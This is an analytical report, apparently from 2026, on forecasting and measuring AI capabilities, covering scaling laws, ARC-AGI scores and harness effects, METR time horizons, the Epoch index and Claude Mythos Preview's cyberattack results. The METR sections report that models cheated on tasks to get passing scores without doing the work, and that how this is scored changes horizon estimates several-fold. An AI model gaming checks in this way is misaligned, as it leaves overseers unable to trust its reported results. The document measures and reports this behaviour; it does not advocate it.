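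A model's skills are harder to predict than its loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, also led by Lourie, in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved reliably with scale. Better metrics reduce this irregularity but don't remove it. The paper also cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if nobody knows in advance what those abilities will be. If that held generally, developers could work out the relation between loss and skill once and reuse it. Zhao and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because their training runs differed only in the random seed but still produced models with different abilities.

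Finding an accurate scaling law can require testing many training settings. Lourie and colleagues trained models with between 4 and 34 million parameters and varied settings such as how quickly the model learns. When they tried 4 combinations of settings for each model size, no scaling law was visible. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

Some results are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a formula with just two adjustable numbers describes how benchmark accuracy grows with the training budget, for models of up to 17 billion parameters. The formula applies when developers keep the ratio of training data to model size fixed. Training after the main run further complicates this relationship. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training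 often brings out latent abilities, so models with similar compute can perform very differently.

When small models all score zero on a task, researchers have no trend from which to predict how larger models will perform. They can have the small models attempt each problem repeatedly until they succeed, but this can take a great deal of computation. They can also fine-tune the models, which means training them further on examples of the task. They then measure how performance changes with the number of examples and extrapolate back to a model that has had none.

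The most detailed error figures come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, who use hints in a similar way. They give a model part of a worked solution, for example the first 30 percent of it, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Small models that fail the original problem succeed more often as the hint gets longer. The researchers then fit one S-shaped surface to the scores:

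accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, and H is the amount of help. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models that are still failing, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and the three βs set its position and steepness. Entering a larger model's size and setting H to zero gives a forecast of its unaided score.

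Forecasts that used hints had a median error of 4.3 percentage points across three benchmarks, which ranged from grade-school math to expert-level questions. A standard method that ignores hints had a median error of 21 points. In one case, the standard method used two small models to predict that a larger one would score close to 100 percent on a math competition. The larger model scored 12 percent, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

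For Delphi they used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that can see the solution influences each token. They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the largest model's score on grade-school math problems. That model, trained with a thousand times as much compute, scored 25.9 percent. Their forecast was within 3 points, while the standard method's was 13 points too low. Using more seeds also helped here. The average error across nine forecasts from different sets of smaller models was 3.3 points with all the available seeds and 10.2 points with one seed per size.

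These are good results by the standards of the field, but the tests were fairly favorable. The main comparisons leave out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero, so they give little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The method also needs problems with verified solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried it on safety tests or on tasks where a model acts over many steps. Delphi was their only model series built specifically to study scaling, and its largest model used about 1/200 of the training compute estimated for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

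### Before training and after testing

Policy writers have mostly taken the addition example at face value. Ganguli and colleagues used it to warn that harmful skills could appear just as abruptly. Macgillivray, a former Biden administration official, wrote in 2024 that models did no better than chance on three-digit sums until they suddenly improved, with "no particular way of predicting" when. By then, Schaeffer and colleagues had shown smooth progress on four-digit sums in the same family of models. The example is now weak evidence that new skills are unpredictable, although it still illustrates how quickly a useful one can arrive.

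Macgillivray wants laws that do not depend on a particular future ability and that Congress and agencies revise as they learn more. This advice makes sense whether an ability seems sudden because of the model, the metric or a lack of testing. His example is the 1975 fuel-economy law, in which Congress set targets without knowing if carmakers could meet them. But by his own account those standards stagnated from 1985 to 2011, which makes the law a poor precedent for revising rules on AI.

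An official can reasonably ask a developer for two forecasts before a large training run. One is the expected loss, which the developer can probably estimate closely if it uses familiar methods. The other is the expected score on named benchmarks, with a margin of error of at least several points. Outsiders can rarely make either forecast because they don't have the smaller models on which the forecasts are based. The developer should also report how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

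A forecasting error of several percentage points may be too large for a dangerous skill. If a model completes a harmful task in 1 percent of its attempts, someone who makes fifty independent attempts has about a 39 percent chance of at least one success. At 5 percent per attempt, the chance is 92 percent. A forecast that is off by 4 points could therefore miss most of the increase in risk.

Testers can learn some things only from the finished model, such as whether its training run produced a skill that similar runs sometimes miss, and what later training and access to tools have added. They can look only for skills that someone has thought of, and a model may fail a test because they prompted it the wrong way. For example, having large models write out their reasoning improved their results without further training. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*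 that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. Testers who find no dangerous skill should therefore record how they looked for it, and test again when someone finds a better way to prompt the model or connects it to new tools.

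## OpenAI's o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Frazier and colleagues argued that AI was advancing rapidly, and their main evidence was o3's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, has since released two harder versions, and scores on them help show how far that result generalized.

### The puzzles and the earlier scores

Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. An answer counts only if every square is right. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the test in 2019, wanted to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems, which a test of memorized skills cannot show.

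People find the tasks easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. The best score by o3, 87.5 percent, was about ten points lower, though it exceeded the 85 percent that Frazier and colleagues give for human performance.

OpenAI's o3 was a large advance for general-purpose language models, but specialized programs already scored nearly as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the usual history of the scores, from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, and then to o3. Several other systems had done much better than GPT-4o, however. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* lists 32 percent for o1, o3's predecessor, and 53 percent for a method by the researcher Jeremy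 Berman. His method combined the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a code interpreter and genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions. ARC Prize adds that brute-force search had reached up to 50 percent years earlier, and that a large group of low-compute contest entries could together score 81 percent on the private tasks.

### More computation per answer

OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to good ones. This taught o3 to reason at length before answering. Developers could then improve results by increasing test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering) as well as by training larger models.

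ARC Prize tested o3 at two settings on 100 private tasks. With 6 attempts per task, o3 scored 75.7 percent at about $27 per task. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5 percent at about $4,560 per task. Paying a person to solve a task costs roughly $5. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra money paid for more attempts of about the same length. These additional attempts cut the failure rate by about half, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. With only 100 tasks, chance could move either score by several points.

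The costs are estimates and have changed repeatedly. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives an initial figure of $6,677 for 400 public tasks at the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. ARC Prize later recalculated the costs using another OpenAI model's prices. A forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), gives $200 per task for the 75.7 percent result. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to a third price list, which gives the $27 figure. At $200 per task, the 100 private tasks alone would have cost twice the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit.

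Chollet could only guess how o3 worked, but he thought it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with a second model judging which were promising, and so put together a new method for each puzzle. He believed older language models could only retrieve methods they had already learned, and he concluded that a bigger GPT-4 would never have achieved o3's scores. Later evidence supports that conclusion. In March 2026, the newest language models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on the original puzzles.

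He called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" but did not think it was AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected it to score below 30 percent on the coming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95 percent. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the version that earned the scores.

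### From 3 percent to over 90

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grids with harder rules. At least two members of the public solved each task, although the average person scores about 60 percent. In May 2025, the released version of o3 scored 3.0 percent at its medium setting. This result is only loosely comparable with December's, because the December version was different and medium was not the released version's highest setting. Still, a general ability to adapt to new problems should have carried over better to puzzles in the same format.

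The scores rose quickly from late 2025. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* lists 17.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in November, 31.1 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 45.1 percent for Google's Deep Think. A December post by ARC Prize, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, gives 54 percent, at $30 per task, for the company Poetiq's system, which used a program to refine Gemini 3 Pro's answers. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified without such a program, scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 per task. By July 2026, the best score was above 90 percent.

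Frazier and colleagues were therefore right to expect more rapid gains, at least on puzzles like these. But o3's score was weak evidence for that forecast, because the later gains needed new models and new programs built around them. Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributes the high scores to developers' efforts to optimize for the test.

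### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

In March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the grids with short turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A model that finishes a game still loses points if it needs more actions than people do. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 percent on the public ones.

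When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest AI score, 0.37 percent, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. ARC Prize then revised the scores, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set of tests and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

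The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each screen, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still read its recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out much of the game again each turn.

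The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model to keep the private reasoning and condense long records. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
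| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also cost less with the Provider Adapter at every effort level. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

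Many headlines compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a huge improvement. OpenAI had shown in July that retaining the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that these settings matter.

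The Standard harness is useful for comparing developers, but an official who wants to know what people can do with a product needs a test that resembles the product. If a law imposed duties on any model that scored above 75 percent, it would have to specify which harness to use, because Astra would be covered under one and exempt under the other.

ARC Prize, which built the test, had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they solved a game. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

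Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent. These scores probably come from the Provider Adapter, so they are not comparable with Astra's 62.7 percent.

### How much of the jump remains

ARC Prize chooses tasks that people can do and current models cannot, so the first scores are near zero however fast the models are improving. Suppose models start with a score of 1 percent, and their odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) triple every three months. Their quarterly scores will be 1, 3, 8, 21, 45, 71, 88 and 96 percent. The improvement is steady, but a graph of the scores looks flat at first and then rises sharply. The rise is especially steep when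 the tasks are about equally difficult, because a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them.

How long scores stay flat depends partly on when the test was built. Chollet published the original puzzles years before language models could solve them, while ARC Prize built the later versions when models were already much closer to solving such puzzles. Each new version has lasted less time than the one before, but this is therefore weak evidence that progress is accelerating.

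Because odds have no upper limit, they also allow a rough correction for this effect. The rise from 5 to 75.7 percent in the seven months between GPT-4o and o3 multiplied the odds by about 59, or nearly six doublings. The earlier rate is harder to estimate, since GPT-3 may have had a small chance of success despite scoring zero. If that chance was 0.5 percent, the odds doubled about every 14 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4o; if it was 0.1 percent, about every 8 months. On these assumptions, o3 was between three and a half and six and a half years ahead of the trend for OpenAI's language models.

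The jump is still large after the correction, though o3's training on ARC puzzles and its repeated attempts may account for part of it. More than half of the gain in odds had already come with o1, so the break began with the first reasoning models. o3 raised the odds less than threefold compared with Berman's 53 percent.

The same calculation makes Astra's result look less abrupt. On the Standard harness, the odds doubled about every three weeks from March to July, and at about the same rate from July to September. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model "a meaningful step change", but its Standard score was roughly on the March-to-July trend. The trend is fragile because it rests on three scores, and odds are a crude way to compare scores that measure efficiency. There are too few earlier Provider Adapter scores to check the 99.9 percent score the same way.

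Still, a score on one kind of puzzle does not measure general progress. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, well above the average person, but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3, although the choice of harness may explain some of that gap. o3's score in December 2024 gave officials a good reason to test reasoning models for dangerous skills straight away, but they could not predict from it what those tests would find.

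## Two long-run measures: task length and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Two other measures cover a longer period than the ARC-AGI scores and have no upper limit. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks they can complete. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress on both measures sped up around 2024.

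### From human working time to a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can run by itself. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

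To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish it as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR uses estimates for some tasks that lack reliable timings. The contractors start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, and someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

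METR then gives the model tools for working on a computer and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The last step, which METR describes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is to fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(b × (log2 h − log2 t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon (t = h), the term in brackets is zero. The S-shaped function σ equals 0.5 at zero, so the model's chance of success is 50 percent.

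Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of four hours. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on 16-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on four-hour tasks, so they quadruple when a task is a quarter as long. On the same curve, the model would complete about 94 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks. It would complete 99 percent of tasks that are about ten minutes long. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

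A success rate of 50 percent also averages over very different tasks. An early estimate put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with 228 tasks instead of 170, a version it calls Time Horizon 1.1. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. The table mixes figures from before and after that correction.

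| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | Before |
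| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | After |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), published about a month after the correction. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, has only a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

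### Why the doubling time ranges from seven months to 89 days

METR has published several doubling times for the same series. They depend on where the fitted line starts and on which tasks the models attempted.

| Models released | Original tasks | Tasks since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

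A trend line that starts in 2019 averages the slower early years with the faster recent ones, which gives a doubling time of about seven months. A line that starts in 2024 covers only the faster years, but it is based on far fewer models, and METR gives no interval for that row. The revised series from 2019 reuses the original estimates for the oldest models because METR did not retest them.

Changing the tasks made the trend line steeper without any change in the models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. At a doubling time of 131 days, the increase for GPT-5 equals nearly three months of progress. The correction in March seems to have affected the trend less. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, shows a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days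 since 2023.

A subtler problem is that multiplying human time by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that it does. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

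A model that improved at a constant rate would move quickly through the easy range and then appear to slow down. GPT-4 started in that range, and so did GPT-4o, which METR put at about 5 minutes. Some of the fast growth in the fits from 2023 and 2024 may therefore come from the measuring scale. However, horizons kept growing quickly after they left that range. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. Two models with wide uncertainty intervals are weak evidence, but they don't suggest a return to a seven-month doubling time.

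### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks, like the ARC-AGI puzzles, are informative for only a few years, so no single one can compare GPT-4 with the models of 2026. Epoch AI links them using item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. The basic formula gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness:

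expected score = σ(steepness × (ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. A computer searches for the ability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the scores. This doesn't require a score for every model on every benchmark, as long as the groups of models tested on each benchmark overlap. If models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C were both tested on a hard one, B's two scores indicate how much harder the second benchmark is, which is enough to place A and C on the same scale.

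The formula corrects for the way benchmark scores rise slowly near the bottom and top of their range, as the odds calculation does for the ARC-AGI scores. The size of a point and the position of zero are arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 25 percent more ability than 120.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) cites Epoch's main result. Ho and colleagues, who developed the index, fitted a piecewise-linear trend (straight lines with different slopes) to the best score achieved up to each date. They found a statistically significant break near April 2024, when the yearly rise in the best score went from about 8 points to about 15.

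These rates match METR's surprisingly well. The writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year is a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year is a doubling every four months. The two measures are not fully independent, though. The rule comes from the models that METR tested, and both measures rely mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

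The same progress is therefore linear on the index and exponential in hours of human work.

### A jump or a change of slope?

A single jump gives later models a fixed lead over the old trend, while a faster rate of progress makes the lead grow. Epoch's result describes a growing lead, with the best score rising 15 points a year instead of 8. That puts it 7 points ahead of the old trend after one year and 14 after two. Gaining 14 points would have taken 21 months at the old rate. Epoch's fit joins two sloping lines, so it cannot by itself rule out a jump, but the fast growth in METR's horizons through early 2026 also points to a lasting change of rate.

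Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such comparisons. He argues that calling one advance bigger than another requires a scale whose units all represent the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property. If a point near the top of the ECI represents less real improvement than a point near the bottom, some of the acceleration is an illusion, and if it represents more, the acceleration is understated. Someone could relabel the scale so that a gradual bend became a straight line, and with so few leading models it is hard to tell a gradual bend from a sharp one. The index can still rank models fairly safely, but "progress nearly doubled" means only that index scores rose nearly twice as fast.

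Baciak and colleagues accept the acceleration and draw a much broader conclusion from it. They argue that AI follows punctuated equilibrium, a pattern from evolutionary biology in which species change little for long periods and then change quickly. They divide AI's history since 1943 into five eras and the current era into shorter epochs, with boundaries that include GPT-3 in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. They call Epoch's result "independent, quantitative evidence" for this pattern.

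Epoch's trend looks more like evidence against a pattern of stasis and sudden leaps. Stasis would appear as a nearly flat line and a leap as a nearly vertical one, but the best score was already rising by 8 points a year before the break, and the faster rate then lasted. The break also comes five months before the nearest of the paper's boundaries. METR's doubling times, which the paper cites as corroboration, likewise show one growth rate followed by a higher one. A straight line can hide small steps between individual models, so bursts lasting a few months remain possible, but they would be much smaller than the paper's eras and epochs.

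Baciak and colleagues' formal test for a leap measures how use is spread across AI systems, not how capable the systems are. They take each system's share of use, p, and calculate the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p ln p. A leap occurs when H rises faster than a critical rate. Entropy is zero when everyone uses one system and 0.69 when two systems split the market equally. A price cut could therefore produce a "leap" with no change in capability, and a model so good that it drove out every competitor would make H fall. They leave the full empirical calibration to future work. They may be right that the AI industry reorganizes in bursts, and the launch of ChatGPT is a good example, but a capability index is the wrong evidence for that claim.

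The slope may since have changed a second time. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic for which it had seen results from unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. According to the report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

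The unreleased models help distinguish a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and the rate otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, officials who relied on public data could reasonably have expected the old rate to continue while Anthropic had evidence that it would not.

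The evidence for this second change is weaker than for the first. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. Naam adds that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Outsiders also cannot check the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

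### A law that takes two years

Suppose a legislature needs 24 months to pass a proposed law and bring it into force. Over that time, task length grows by a factor of 2^(24/d), where d is the doubling time in months. The last column of the table starts from a task length of 16 hours and assumes a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth | A 16-hour horizon becomes |
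|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11-fold | About 170 hours, or one month's work |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | About 1,000 hours, or six months' work |
| 89 days | 8.2 | Nearly 300-fold | About 4,700 hours, or more than two years' work |

The slowest and fastest forecasts differ by a factor of 27, although METR derived both rates from essentially the same series. The fastest rate has a precedent in the 21 months between GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 with a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is a 144-fold increase, or a doubling about every 88 days, though given the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the true increase could be anywhere from 60-fold to nearly 800-fold. A legislature that began work in May 2024 and planned for a seven-month doubling time would have expected an eightfold increase over those 21 months.

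None of these factors measures how many times riskier or more useful a model has become. The model in the earlier example has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of four. If its horizon grows 64-fold and the curve keeps its shape, its odds of success on every task also grow 64-fold. Its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 94 to 99.9 percent, which few users would notice, while its success rate on 64-hour tasks rises from 20 to 94 percent. If a dangerous project takes an expert 64 hours, the same growth makes a previously unreliable model dependable for that project.

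So the effect depends on how long the important tasks are, which the trend doesn't measure. Economic value depends on how much of people's work consists of tasks in the range where the model's success rate is changing. Danger depends on task length too, but also on who has access to the model and how good the defenses are. As with any threshold effect, the trend is useful to legislators only if somebody has found the threshold, in this case by measuring how long the task takes people.

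### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and it is running out of hard ones. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those, and the other 26 have estimated lengths. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not confidently estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. Lee therefore argues that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 is real or a statistical artifact. METR's David Rein also describes the measurement as "extremely noisy."

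Cheating makes the problem worse. When a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, METR has to decide how to count that run. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimates in June 2026 were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. METR does not consider these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, a change in the scoring rule alone could look like a year and a half of progress.

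A model's time horizon also depends on the success rate required. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at four hours for 80 percent success, at most a quarter of its horizon for 50 percent success. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice of success rate has little effect on the doubling time, but it greatly affects estimates of what a model can do reliably today. A company that wants to replace an employee may need 99 percent success, while an attacker who can try many times may need far less than 50 percent.

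The public series also has gaps. METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In early September 2026, its page still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a time-horizon estimate.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR rejects the suggestion that its chart shows AI will soon replace many office workers, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing it online with that message. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, shifting goals and results that no program can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed widely, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

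Companies have recently begun to publish figures for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the share they completed rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

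A rough curve through the two October figures gives a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours. Months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. The gap is wider at 80 percent reliability. Naam estimates that horizon on real tasks at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favor, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates derived from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

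Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. I think OpenAI's figures support him on the current level of real-world ability but are more mixed on how fast it is growing.

In October, the agents succeeded on 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours, compared with 23 percent of tasks half as long in March. The task length they could handle at a modest success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Naam instead compares June with October and uses the 80 percent horizon, which grew much more slowly.

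Both findings can be true if success came to depend less on task length. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the agents' odds of completing it, but in October it cut them by only about 37 percent. Such gains improve reliability more on long tasks than on short ones. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them.

METR has started to test less tidy work. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, including a constrained race to train a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update on skills relevant to AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage,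 reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The results were worse where the work needed judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Ratings like these cannot be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

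## Claude Mythos Preview and cyberattack skill

Sudden gains in AI capability matter most to governments when they change what attackers can do. The example people cited most often in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7 but withheld from the public because of its skill at attacking software. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

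### Results on simulated networks

The best independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves industrial systems. The table combines the April results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* with the May results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

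| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 16 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10 | 22 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

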